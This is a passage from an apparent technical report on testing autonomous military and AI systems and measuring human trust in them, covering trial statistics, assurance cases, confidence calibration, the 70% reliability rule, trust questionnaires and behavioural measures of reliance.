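The confidence interval is the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. With a gain of 1 from success, a loss of 9 from failure and a fallback worth 0, delegating to the robot makes sense only if its chance of success exceeds 90%. In dry sand, even the bottom of the interval is above 90%. In wet clay, the best estimate is above 90%, but the true rate could be as low as 80%, so the engineer needs more trials before she relies on the robot there. The overall figure of 97% doesn't show this difference, and it would have been different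 if the testers had buried more of the mines in clay.

The engineer needs the row for snow as much as the others, though it is easy to leave out. It marks the edge of the robot's operating envelope, the range of conditions in which testers have shown that the robot works acceptably. Guessing how a system will behave beyond that edge is riskier with machine learning than with most engineering. A bridge that has held ten tonnes will normally hold five, because engineers understand how steel carries a load. The Department of Defense warns that a learned component may have no comparable physical model behind it. A vehicle that brakes whenever it sees a certain shade of red, to use the department's example, could pass every test that used real stop signs.

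Each row also needs a date and a software version. Repeating every trial after every update would be very expensive, so the Department suggests isolating safety-critical code from the rest. A change to the map display would then need only light testing, while a change to the mine detector would need the full set of trials.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose the testers go back to the dry sand with 300 new mines and the robot finds all of them. If its true failure rate is f and the trials are independent, the chance of a perfect record is (1 − f)³⁰⁰. A robot that misses one mine in a hundred would have a chance of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of finding all 300. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%.

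If a system completes n trials without a failure, its highest plausible failure rate is roughly 3/n. That limit is nearly 10% after 30 trials, and lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. To support a limit of 1%, testers need about 300 trials if none fail and about 470 if one does.

Whether a 1% error rate is good enough depends on how often the system will face the task. The coalition flew 41,000 sorties in the 2003 Iraq war, so a 1% error rate would have meant about 400 misclassified aircraft.

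The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that conditions in the field resemble those in the test. Three hundred passes over the same mine in the same lane are closer to one trial than to 300. An enemy can also deliberately make field conditions differ from the test. If the robot misses one rare type of mine, it may fail 1% of the time in a test with a normal mix of mines, but every time against an enemy who notices the weakness and lays only that type. The Department of Defense recommends adversarial testing, in which testers look for such weaknesses, but a search that finds none is hard to convert into a failure rate.

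According to the Department, simulators that run faster than real time can test a system in trillions of scenarios, but only by simplifying the world. Trillions of runs remove almost all the statistical uncertainty about the simulated robot, but they don't show how closely it resembles the real one, so testers repeat some of the scenarios live. If the results disagree, the cause is usually a mistaken assumption in the simulation, which the testers correct before running it again.

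### Assurance cases, certification and monitoring

A table of results does not decide whether anyone should use the robot. An assurance case connects the results to that decision by breaking a general claim into smaller ones and giving an argument and evidence for each. For the robot, the main claim might be that engineers can rely on it to clear lanes in dry sand without rechecking them by hand:

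| Smaller claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The robot finds nearly all mines in dry sand | A failure rate below about 1% is acceptable for this job | 300 mines found out of 300 |
| It does not work on wet ground | A moisture sensor stops it at the edge of wet patches | Trials along the edges of wet patches |
| Engineers use it correctly | Trained crews clear by hand wherever it stops | Records from a field exercise |

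The last row is there because Tate includes correct use in his definition of trustworthiness. A good assurance case also lists possible *defeaters*, facts that would undermine a claim. In this case, a defeater might be that all the test mines were metal, while the enemy also uses plastic ones. The team would then have to run new trials or narrow its claim to metal mines.

The Department of Defense acknowledges that it is still hard to say how much confidence a whole assurance case deserves. If a case rests on three smaller claims that are independent and each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all three are true is only about 86%.

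Some "trustworthiness" scores include no performance results. Pomales and Charnetzki propose a "trustworthiness metric" based on checklists of choices made during development, such as whether end users helped to write the requirements and whether designers specified how to monitor the AI model. The answers help testers plan. For example, testers work up to the hardware's limits if the designers have defined them, and otherwise test until the hardware fails. But a high score shows only that the developers were careful. It doesn't measure how often the system succeeds, so comparing an operator's trust with it would be of little use.

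The Department of Defense recommends *task-based certification*, which approves a system for particular tasks and adds others as it improves, much as human trainees earn qualifications one at a time. The robot might be certified for dry sand this year and for wet clay after more trials. This suits calibrated trust better than a single approval because operators learn which functions to rely on. The Army failed to distinguish Patriot's use against missiles from its ability to tell missiles from aircraft, and a certificate covering only the first would have made that distinction. However, realistic scenarios are expensive to build, and judging a complex task can be partly subjective.

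Another of its methods, *runtime assurance*, wraps the autonomous software in a simpler program that monitors the system as it operates and can take over to put it in a safe state. The Department says that with a validated monitor, the rest of the system can be certified on weaker evidence. This is a considerable advantage when there are too many conditions to test. But a monitor can prevent only dangers that its designers have defined and that it can sense. It could stop the robot from leaving its lane, but it could catch a missed mine only if it detected mines better than the robot did. The monitor also needs testing, and the Department considers defining the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour a significant challenge.

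Finally, *performance growth curves* track failures, losses of control or wrong decisions over time, so that managers can predict when a system will be good enough. If successive versions of the robot missed 12, 6 and 3 mines in every hundred, the next might miss one or two. But most of the models behind these curves ignore changes in the environment, so a curve could show the same improvement just because the later trials took place on easier ground. The prediction can help managers schedule the next test, but they still need to run it.

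### Can the system report its own reliability?

Many AI systems attach a confidence figure to each answer. If these figures are accurate, an operator can use them to judge how far to trust each answer, which she can't do from average success rates alone. Testers can check the figures by running the system on cases with known answers, grouping its answers by stated confidence and calculating the success rate in each group. About 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence should be right.

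This takes many cases. If 41 of 50 such answers are right, the success rate is 82%, but the confidence interval runs from 69% to 91%, so the system's stated confidence may still be accurate. With 410 of 500 right, the interval narrows to about 78% to 85%, which shows that the system is overconfident.

Researchers often summarise the result as the average gap between stated confidence and success rate, weighted by the number of cases in each group. A small gap can still be useless to an operator. If a system reports 95% confidence in every answer and is right 95% of the time, it has no gap, but the operator cannot use its confidence to decide which answers to doubt. *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (2026) describes a model for diagnosing network faults that came close to this pattern. The model reported exactly 0.95 confidence in 74 of 104 test cases, and its accuracy did not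 rise steadily with its confidence. A score based partly on whether the model gave the same answer in repeated runs worked better.

Confidence figures can also be useful for sorting cases, even if nobody reads them as exact probabilities. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), an AI agent kept a diagnosis if its confidence was at least 0.70 and otherwise passed the case to a clinician. The researchers had set the threshold so that the agent would keep about half of the cases. Across 546 hospital admissions, only four of the diagnoses it kept, or about 1.5%, were wrong. One of the four was a missed case of gallstone pancreatitis, in which the agent was confident partly because the work-up included no test for pancreatic enzymes. When the researchers added an enzyme result from the patient's record, the agent still gave the wrong diagnosis, but its confidence fell to 0.62,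 low enough to send the case to a clinician.

A higher threshold leaves more work for people. *RadAnnotate* (2026) tested language models that label findings in radiology reports. For one type of label, raising the threshold from 0.36 to 0.91 increased the share of correct labels from 92.7% to 97.8%, but the share of cases the model could handle fell from 98.8% to 64.6%.

Withholding uncertain answers can also protect people from bad advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) looked at cases in which an AI's diagnosis was wrong. Clinicians were right in 63% of these cases when they worked alone, 53% when they saw the AI's answer, and 62% when the AI withheld its uncertain answers. However, they also missed more diagnoses when the AI withheld answers.

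### The 70% rule

Writers on automation often repeat that an aid with a reliability below about 70% is worse than no aid. Such a rule would let testers turn a success rate directly into a decision. The figure comes from a 2007 review by the engineering psychologists Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon. They took 35 comparisons from 16 studies between people working with and without an imperfect aid, and scored each by whether the aid made a statistically significant difference. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed from harm to benefit at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

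Rein and colleagues re-examined this result because the Federal Aviation Administration was considering whether to show warnings from its Conflict Probe on air traffic controllers' main radar display. The system warns controllers up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft may come too close, but many controllers thought it gave too many false alarms. Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies and measured the size of each effect instead of only its statistical significance. Their fitted line crossed zero at 65% reliability, close to the original figure. But the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, and reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the results.

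The evidence of harm was also narrow. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse. Wickens and Dixon co-wrote both, and the tasks were similar flying tasks. Rein and colleagues note that without these two studies there would have been no crossover point to estimate. In another laboratory, an aid that was 67% reliable greatly improved performance on a visual search task.

Two aids with the same reliability can also have very different effects. One of the two studies that found harm compared two aids that were each right 60% of the time. The first caught every event but raised false alarms on 80% of the occasions when nothing was wrong, and performance fell sharply. The second raised no false alarms but caught only 20% of events, and its effects were mixed. The reliability figure itself depends on what testers count. The Conflict Probe passed the 65% mark if testers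 gave it credit for every pair of aircraft it correctly ignored, but fell short if they gave it no credit for these.

A fixed threshold also leaves out how well the person performs without help. Advice that is right 70% of the time could help a novice who is right half the time but mislead an expert who is right 95% of the time. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold nearer 75%, and describes aids as improving performance when they are more reliable than the person alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, gives an example in which people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People did much better with the aid than without it, but would have done better still by always following it.

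An aid's value also depends on whether it has information that the person lacks. If both are looking at the same blurred image, their agreement adds little, but people tend to treat it as independent confirmation. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models this mistake mathematically. A person who combined the evidence perfectly would never do worse with the aid than without it, but one who counts shared evidence twice can, and in some of these cases a more capable AI makes the pair less accurate. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that when the evidence overlaps heavily, relying on the AI alone is best as soon as it is more capable than the person. When the overlap is moderate, a person with an aid remains the better choice until the AI's advantage is larger. These results are theoretical, but they suggest that no single threshold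 applies to every system. The 70% rule is a useful warning that weak aids can do harm, but it is not a sound basis for certifying a system.

### Is trustworthiness any easier to measure than trust?

One argument for measuring trustworthiness is that it is more objective than trust. Critics can reply that trustworthiness also depends on the user, the goal and the context, that tests never cover everything, and that learning systems change after they are tested.

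*A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems* (Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 128 works and finds no agreed list of what trustworthiness includes. Some frameworks have five characteristics and others more than 40. The paper proposes reducing these to two broad requirements: the system dependably does what it should (*ability*), and people can assess it well enough to have justified confidence in it (*assessability*). Ability covers validity, reliability, safety, security and resilience, for which engineers have established measures such as the average time between failures. Assessability covers transparency, explainability, interpretability and accountability, whose measures are less standardised.

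Máté and colleagues illustrate the model with a robot vacuum cleaner. Its users want it to clean the whole floor, free itself when it gets stuck and keep its camera footage private. Certification agencies want evidence of electrical safety and a record of who has had access to the data. The two groups therefore need different measurements.

This shows that trustworthiness is relative, but not that it is subjective. A car's braking distance depends on the road, the tyres and the load, but engineers can still measure it for each combination. Likewise, two people who disagree about what a vacuum cleaner is for can agree that it covered 96% of the floor.

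The two requirements are more useful when measured separately, because a robot that finds 99% of mines could be impossible to understand, while one that finds 80% could explain itself well. To calibrate her trust, the engineer needs to compare it with the robot's success rate, and assessability affects how easily she can learn that rate. Máté and colleagues, who have not yet validated their model, also suggest checking that trustworthiness scores correlate with the trust that users and other stakeholders report. This would defeat the purpose of calibration, because if people overtrust a system, an accurate trustworthiness score should be lower than the trust they report.

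A more serious difficulty is that the same machine can produce different results with different users. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study in which more than 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses used three AI tools on ten historical patient cases. Accurate advice improved their performance, misleading advice made it worse, and explanations did not reliably prevent the damage. The study recommends that organisations evaluate people and algorithms together, with good, mediocre and poor AI performance. Better aids alone do not solve the problem. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 participants, found that people used diagnostic aids less efficiently as the aids became more useful. A complete table of results therefore needs rows for the human-machine team as well as for the machine.

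Systems that keep learning in the field are the hardest to measure. The Department of Defense describes a hypothetical vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which might help it in a forest but severely limit it on bare earth. The department also warns that such a system may lose the ability to handle rare but important situations because it encounters only common ones. A test result therefore describes the system only as it was when tested. Developers can switch off learning between tests, or operators can accept that the results will become less reliable over time. An operator's trust also changes, but a machine is easier to retest than a person. Testers can save a copy of its software and run it through the same situation a thousand times, whereas an operator will remember earlier trials.

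## Measuring trust with questionnaires

The simplest way to find out how far the engineer trusts the mine-clearing robot is to ask her. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications that measure trust in AI use questionnaires. Questionnaires are easy to write and hand out, so the field has many of them, and their quality varies widely.

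The engineer rated her trust in the robot at 4 out of 7. She may have been thinking of its mine detector, its steering or the company that built it. She might have said 5 the day before, and a colleague with the same opinion might have said 6. A good scale reduces these doubts, but doesn't remove them, by combining the answers to several questions that researchers have already tested on other people.

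### How researchers build and check a scale

Researchers developing a trust scale first define trust, because without a definition nobody can check whether the scale covers it. They then draw on theory, older questionnaires and expert advice to write a large pool of statements, or *items*, such as "the robot does its job consistently", and ask a sample of people to rate each one. Experts who review questionnaires about human-robot interaction for the HRI Scale Database, a website, look for at least ten respondents per item, so a pool of 30 items calls for at least 300 people.

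Next, the researchers look for items whose ratings rise and fall together. Suppose that people who find the robot reliable nearly always find it consistent too, but that neither rating helps predict whether they understand how it works. *Factor analysis*, the usual statistical technique, would then represent the first two items by one underlying quantity, called a *factor*, and the item about understanding by another. An item's *loading* measures how closely it follows its factor. For a scale with a single factor, Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, prefer at least four items with loadings above 0.6. An exploratory analysis estimates the number of factors from the data, while a confirmatory analysis tests a structure the researchers specified in advance.

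The items for each factor should also agree with each other, which researchers call *internal consistency*. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. If a scale has k equally variable items and the average correlation between two of them is r, then

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

A long scale can look consistent even though its items are only loosely related. With an average correlation of 0.3 between items, three items give an alpha of 0.56 and twelve give 0.84. Razin and Feigh ask for an alpha above 0.7 from an experimental scale and above 0.8 from an established one, but they treat values above 0.95 as a sign of redundancy. A questionnaire that repeated "I trust the robot" twelve times would have a nearly perfect alpha but would give the tester little more information than one question. Alpha also assumes that all items reflect a single factor, so it can't show that they do.

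Construct validity, which is whether an instrument measures the thing it is named after, is much harder to establish than internal consistency. Answers to twelve questions about the robot's looks could be perfectly consistent and have nothing to do with trust. Researchers therefore predict how a real trust score would behave and then test those predictions. The score should correlate with measures of related things, such as a general tendency to trust machines, and less with measures of different things, such as mood. It should also be higher for a machine that works than for one that doesn't.

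That last prediction concerns sensitivity. To measure the engineer's trust before and after an exercise, a tester needs a scale whose score changes when her trust changes and otherwise stays the same. A scale can distinguish trusting people from distrustful ones and still be too coarse to detect how a single day in the field changes one person's trust.

### The main instruments

The most popular scale, published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000, has 12 items. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) records that they began the work for the US Air Force. Respondents rate from 1 to 7, for example, how deceptive or dependable a system seems, how wary they are of it and how confident they are in it. Jian, Bisantz and Drury intended a single score, which the researcher calculates by reversing the answers to the five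 negative items and averaging them with the answers to the seven positive ones.

Jian and her co-authors derived the items from vocabulary rather than from a theory of trust. They reduced 176 words to 30 and used the judgements of 30 students to group them by meaning. Razin and Feigh point out that the groups differed for trust between people and trust in machines, and that the published scale follows the groups for people. For example, the students grouped "integrity" with "honour" for people but not for machines, where it may have meant soundness. Jian and her co-authors also dropped words such as "competence" and "predictable" because these words carried too little emotion. Researchers nevertheless often use the scale to measure trust in a machine's competence.

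On Kristin Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale-HRI, respondents estimate what percentage of the time a robot will be dependable, unresponsive, supportive and so on. HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024) lists a version with 40 items and a short version that should have 14, though the reviewers could identify only 11 of them. Percentages for single items seem well suited to calibration, because a tester could compare the engineer's estimate for "reliable" with the robot's 97 mines out of 100. But the overall score on the long form also reflects how friendly the robot is and whether it counts as part of the team, so a score of 80% does not mean that the respondent expects the robot to succeed 80% of the time. Schaefer tested 630 people in six rounds, but only the last 102 took part in validating the final scale. Razin and Feigh add that only three of the 172 items she started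 with had loadings above 0.6.

Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses developed the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) for defence testing. Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, explain that until recently researchers could learn about trust only by watching whether people relied on a system, such as one that takes control of an aircraft to stop it hitting the ground. Four of TOAST's nine items concern understanding, such as whether the respondent knows the system's limitations. The other five concern performance, such as whether the system behaves consistently and helps the respondent achieve their goals. Factor analysis supported this division in both military-affiliated and civilian samples.

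The two scores are useful together. An operator who rates performance highly but reports understanding little may overtrust the system, and a test team can respond with training. But people often overestimate how well they understand a machine, so testers should add a few factual questions about when it fails. TOAST also has no items about a system's purpose.

The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, by the psychologists Daniel Ullman and Bertram Malle, focuses on purpose and character. Its 16 items are words or short phrases in four groups: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. The first two groups make up performance trust and the other two moral trust. A respondent might rate how predictable, skilled, honest or principled a robot is. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), Ullman and Malle cut the list from 62 items and reported its reliability,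 but no test of its validity.

| Scale | Length | What it scores | Written for | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jian, Bisantz and Drury | 12 items | One overall score, or separate scores for trust and distrust | Users of any automated system | Comparison with earlier studies |
| Trust Perception Scale-HRI | 40 or 14 items | Mainly how well a robot functions and communicates | People working with robots | Before and after work with a robot |
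| TOAST | 9 items | Understanding and performance | Operators, especially military ones | System tests with little time for questions |
| Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust | 16 items | Reliable, capable, sincere and ethical | People who deal with robots, including social ones | Systems whose honesty or purpose is in doubt |

Razin and Feigh compared 12 influential instruments and rated only two as good for both reliability and validity, neither of them among these four. One is a 39-item questionnaire about specific technologies by the management scholar Harrison McKnight and colleagues, who tested it on 359 people. The other is Moritz Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire. Its 19 items, listed in HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), include statements about whether the system interprets situations correctly, whether its state was always clear and whether its developers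 care about the user's well-being. They therefore cover performance, process and purpose, the three things that Lee and See say people judge. Some newer scales are narrower. Kopka (2025), in *The Trust in AI-Generated Health Advice (TAIGHA) Scale and Short Version (TAIGHA-S)*, presents a questionnaire solely for AI health advice, with separate scores for trust and distrust.

### One question or many

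If the engineer has to stop clearing mines every few minutes to answer 40 questions, she is no longer doing the job that the testers wanted to observe. To measure trust during a task, researchers therefore usually ask one question. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes an experiment in which 75 people tried to recognise images with an automated aid. After each of 40 trials, they marked their current level of trust on a line. These 40 readings per person were enough to follow trust as it rose and fell, whereas a questionnaire at the end would have given only one reading.

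Answers to a single question are noisy, however. Razin and Feigh, following Körber, warn that they vary a good deal when researchers repeat the question, and that they can't show why trust changed. If the engineer's answer moves from 4 to 5, the tester can't tell whether she has seen the robot do well or has just chosen a different number for the same opinion. Noise matters less for a group, because random variations tend to cancel out. This may explain why *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors*, which compared the Jian scale, the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust and a single question in a COVID-19 triage scenario, found all three equally sensitive to changes in trust. One question may be enough to show that a crew's trust fell after an error, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a particular operator needs retraining.

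Three questions are a reasonable compromise. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) presents a short version of the Jian scale, on which respondents rate their confidence in the system, its reliability and whether they can trust it. In studies of 182 and 180 people, it separated good systems from bad ones about as well as the full scale did. Its alpha was 0.97, which the researchers call excellent. But with three items, an alpha that high requires an average correlation between items of about 0.92, so respondents treated the three statements as nearly synonymous. The short form may add little to a single well-chosen question.

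Long questionnaires are best given before and after the task. The first gives the tester a baseline, including how familiar people are with similar machines and how much they trust technology in general. These factors have the most influence on people who are new to a system. The second shows which parts of their trust changed. If the engineer's rating of the robot's competence rose but her understanding of the robot did not, a single trust rating rising from 4 to 5 would not reveal this.

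Asking people about trust can also lower it. Razin and Feigh note that merely mentioning trust can make people suspicious, much as a salesman's "trust me" does. An engineer who had never wondered whether the robot was deceptive may start to wonder when she sees the question on a form. Each time she repeats the Jian scale, she reads five items about reasons for distrust, which is another reason to keep measurements during a task short and neutral.

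### How good are the scales?

Razin and Feigh examined 173 experiments and found 62 different questionnaires with more than two items. About a third of the experiments used questionnaires that the researchers had written themselves. Of the 62, 24% came with no analysis of reliability or validity, and for another 24% researchers reported only Cronbach's alpha. Reporting was poorest for scales that treat trust as a single factor. Only 17% of the studies using them reported at least some analysis of both reliability and validity, compared with 54% for scales with several factors. The number of studies using unvalidated instruments had also grown over the previous decade. These figures describe only which analyses researchers reported, and a scale can go through every recommended analysis and still do badly.

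The Jian scale has been scrutinized more than most, with mixed results. The most encouraging results come from *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. In two studies of 270 people each, participants read a short description of an AI system, such as a self-driving car or an assistant for choosing a phone plan. Some read about a system that performed well or acted with integrity, and others about one that did not. Scores differed by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations, which are very large effects. Statistical models that included the trust scores explained more than 70% of the variation in how willing people said they were to use the systems.

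Both results make the scale look somewhat better than it is. The researchers wrote the descriptions to make the difference obvious, whereas a test team often wants to know whether a modest software update has changed operators' trust. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, a researcher needs roughly 16/d² people in each. That is about seven people for a difference of 1.5, but nearly 180 for a difference of 0.3. Few military exercises have the 360 operators needed for two groups of that size. The 70% figure comes from comparing two sets of answers that the same people gave minutes apart, and trust scores predict what people do much less well than that.

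Researchers also disagree about whether the scale yields one score or two. Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 people in the United States two videos each, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. One of the two systems behaved well and the other badly: the car seemed not to slow for a pedestrian, or the chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The researchers had registered their plan in advance. They then tested whether the ratings fitted a model with a single factor, as Jian and her co-authors had proposed, or one with separate factors for trust and distrust:

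| Measure of fit | Value wanted | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA (error of approximation) | Below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR (average leftover correlation) | 0.08 or less | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI (improvement on a model with no structure) | 0.95 or more | 0.887 | 0.952 |

The single-factor model failed all three criteria. The two-factor model did much better but still missed the first criterion by a wide margin, so it also leaves something out. Scharowski and colleagues recommend scoring trust and distrust separately. A single score can make an indifferent person and a torn one look almost the same. The indifferent person might answer 4 to every item and score 4.0 overall. The torn person might answer 6 to every item, perhaps because she relies on the robot's detector but suspects its maker of collecting her data, and score 4.3.

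However, the second factor could be an effect of wording. Negative statements tend to group together in factor analysis whatever their subject, partly because some people agree with almost anything and others misread a "not". Razin and Feigh take this possibility seriously, and *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, which also found two factors, could not rule it out. Scharowski and colleagues reply that the two scores relate differently to emotion. Positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, while negative feelings correlated at −0.32 with trust and 0.46 with distrust. This is some evidence of a real difference, but the emotion questionnaire also consists of positive and negative words, so wording could have contributed to this result. A better test would be to phrase the same ideas both ways and see whether the answers group by idea or by phrasing.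 Until someone settles this, reporting both scores is safer, because readers can't recover them from a combined score.

Another problem is bias. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, found that the original scale skews answers toward the positive end, and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. If the form adds half a point to everyone's score, the error cancels out when the tester compares two versions of the robot using the same form, but not when she asks whether 5.5 out of 7 is too much trust for a robot with a 92.5% success rate in wet clay. Calibration depends on that second kind of question, so the most popular scale is least suitable for assessing it.

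Two scales with "trust" in their titles may not measure the same thing. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, compared the Jian scale with one developed by Eric Chancey and colleagues, and found that each measured a distinct kind of trust. A modest lesson is that researchers shouldn't compare or average scores from different scales. Some critics go further and conclude that trust is a folk concept, too loose for science.

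Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the questionnaires they use, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence", usually without checking that the new version still works. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) examines such changes to the Jian scale and warns that they can easily undo its validation. A small change may be harmless, but people react differently to "AI", "robot" and "computer program", so the new version needs at least a pilot study.

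Some items may make no sense for a machine. In one experiment, people read about a robot helping in a fire evacuation and could mark items as inapplicable. Some marked items such as whether the robot was principled, either because they thought no robot could be or because they thought this one could not. The pattern of these answers changed when the scenario was a humanoid robot playing a game, even for items that people had marked as inapplicable to robots in general. Overall trust scores stayed much the same, so this is less of a problem for researchers who need only a total, but individual items and subscales are harder to interpret. Without a "does not apply" option, the engineer may circle 4 because the question is meaningless to her, and a researcher would read that as moderate trust. If she circles 1 because a robot has no principles, the researcher would read it as deep distrust.

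Teams complicate measurement further because a soldier may trust a robot, distrust the sergeant who directs it, and have a separate opinion of the two together. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) starts from the concern that surveys designed to measure trust in human colleagues or automation may miss what is distinctive about teams that include autonomous agents. A *Corrigendum* (2025) in the same volume is relevant to anyone citing its results.

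### Questions about how a machine responds

Researchers at Arizona State University are developing a questionnaire to measure *responsivity*, roughly how well a machine adapts to its user and the situation. They tailor the questions to a particular machine and task. In one scenario, the respondent receives an unverified email that seems to come from the company's IT team. A tester can then ask how well an AI assistant helps with that email instead of whether the assistant has integrity.

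*Validating Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument AI Enabled Systems Using MASTOPIA Testbed* (Lee, 2025) reports early results from a trust questionnaire tried on an experimental platform built for such tests. Participants gave higher scores that varied less when the machine was designed to be more responsive, and questions with a specific context were easier to interpret. But some participants appeared to have copied and pasted their answers, so part of the data may mean very little. The work is at the pilot stage, and Lee's team is still studying how the scores relate to behaviour.

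Even if the instrument works, it measures something different from the other scales. Responsivity is a quality that people see in a machine, and the engineer might find a robot very responsive but still not trust it enough to walk behind it. If testers rewrite the questions for each task, the questions become more relevant but the scores lose some comparability, because a 5 for the email assistant and a 5 for the mine-clearing robot are answers to different questions. Testers can still use the scores to improve one system, but a headquarters shouldn't use them to rank ten.

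### Opinion surveys about systems people have not used

The scales above are for people who have used a system, or have at least watched or read about a specific one. Opinion surveys on military AI, such as Paul Lushenko's survey of US service members, may also have "trust" in their titles, but many of the respondents have never used anything like the systems in question. Commanders can use such surveys to learn where a new technology will meet resistance and which of its features worry people.

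Questionnaires cannot show whether trust is calibrated. If 60% of soldiers say that they would trust a mine-clearing robot, each may be imagining a different robot, so their answers cannot be checked against test results. The soldiers also have nothing at stake when they answer, so their answers are closer to expectations about their own future trust. Those expectations may well be wrong, since people change their minds quickly once they have seen a machine work or fail.

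The 1,485 people in the experiment by Scharowski and colleagues only watched videos, and the participants in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* only read descriptions. In both studies the researchers specified whether the systems behaved well or badly, so the participants' scores provide some evidence about the questionnaire. But much of the evidence for these scales comes from people who were in no danger from the machine, and a scale that works for them may not work for a soldier whom the machine could harm.

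### Choosing a scale

A test team that needs a questionnaire can choose one as follows:

1. State the decision that the score will inform. Comparing two versions of a robot, finding operators who need training and checking calibration call for different instruments.
2. Write down what "trust" means for that decision, and whether it includes the system's purpose and makers as well as its performance.
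3. Read every item of the candidate scales with the real system in mind, and reject a scale if many of its items would puzzle an operator.
4. Look for a factor analysis and a test of validity on people and systems like the team's own. Razin and Feigh suggest McKnight's questionnaire for broad coverage, Körber's where time is shorter, and a six-item scale by Stephanie Merritt for quick measurements of trust in a system's capability.
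5. Use the long form before and after the task, and one to three questions during it.
6. Keep the published wording, or pilot any change. Add a "does not apply" box, and report subscales as well as totals.
7. For calibration, add a direct question that has a checkable answer, such as "Out of 100 mines in wet clay, how many will the robot find?"

Writing a new scale is a last resort for when existing scales miss something essential. Mezzacappa and colleagues judged that this was the case for soldiers with weapons.

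A poor scale is often easy to recognise. It may lack a definition of trust, or the only evidence for it may be a high alpha. Several items may repeat the same phrase, which makes their answers agree for reasons unrelated to trust. A subscale may have only two items, or the sample may be too small for the number of items, such as 50 people for 40 items. There may be no evidence that the score falls when the machine gets worse. Even the popular Jian scale is rated 46% on the HRI Scale Database's checklist, partly because the paper never defines what the scale measures.

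## Measuring trust through what operators do

A questionnaire records what the engineer thinks of the mine-clearing robot. Testers can also record whether she sends it out, watches it, overrules it or goes over its lanes again by hand. They can do this continuously without interrupting her, and she has something at stake when she acts. But reliance isn't the same as trust, and experiments have found a surprisingly weak link between the two.

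### The main measures

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, list five behavioural measures that suit military aviation: delegation, intervention, compliance with recommendations, reliance and response time. Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, a briefing for US military testers, also include monitoring. For the engineer and her robot, the measures might look like this:

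| Measure | What testers record | What could explain it besides trust |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation rate | How often she sends the robot when she could clear the lane herself | Tiredness, orders or lack of time |
| Takeovers | How often she stops the robot or takes the controls | Harder ground, or a wish to stay in practice |
| Checking and monitoring | How often she rechecks a lane, and how long she watches the display | Rules that require checks, or other tasks that need her attention |
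| Response time | How long she takes to act on an alert | Distraction, or an alert that is hard to read |
| Agreement with advice | How often her decision matches the robot's | She would have decided the same way without it |

Testers also need to record whether the robot was right at the time, because taking over may be undertrust if the robot was working but is good judgement if it was failing. Wojton and colleagues warn that mission outcomes alone will not reveal such weaknesses. An engineer who never checks an unreliable robot will still get through safely if the lane has no mines.

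*Exploring the Relationship between Anticipatory Pushing of Information and Teammate Trust* (Bhatti, 2021) tested whether people report more trust in teammates who send them useful information without being asked. Reported trust and unprompted sharing were correlated between human teammates when their equipment was failing, which gives little reason to use such sharing as a measure of trust in a machine.

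### Acting on alarms and staying idle

The robot sounds an alarm when it detects a mine and is otherwise silent. The engineer can depend on it in two ways, by stopping to dig when the alarm sounds and by walking on when it doesn't. Researchers who study alarms call the first *compliance* and the second *reliance*, a much narrower sense of that word than the usual one.

Different errors damage the two behaviours. Patton's (2023) doctoral dissertation in psychology, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reports that false alarms make people respond to alarms more slowly or not at all, while misses make them less willing to accept silence. In one experiment Patton describes, people whose aid missed many events checked the automated task more often when no alarm had sounded. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* reports an experiment in which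 88 people flew a simulated aircraft while handling a separate warning system. It links responding to alarms with trust in signals, and accepting silence with trust in their absence.

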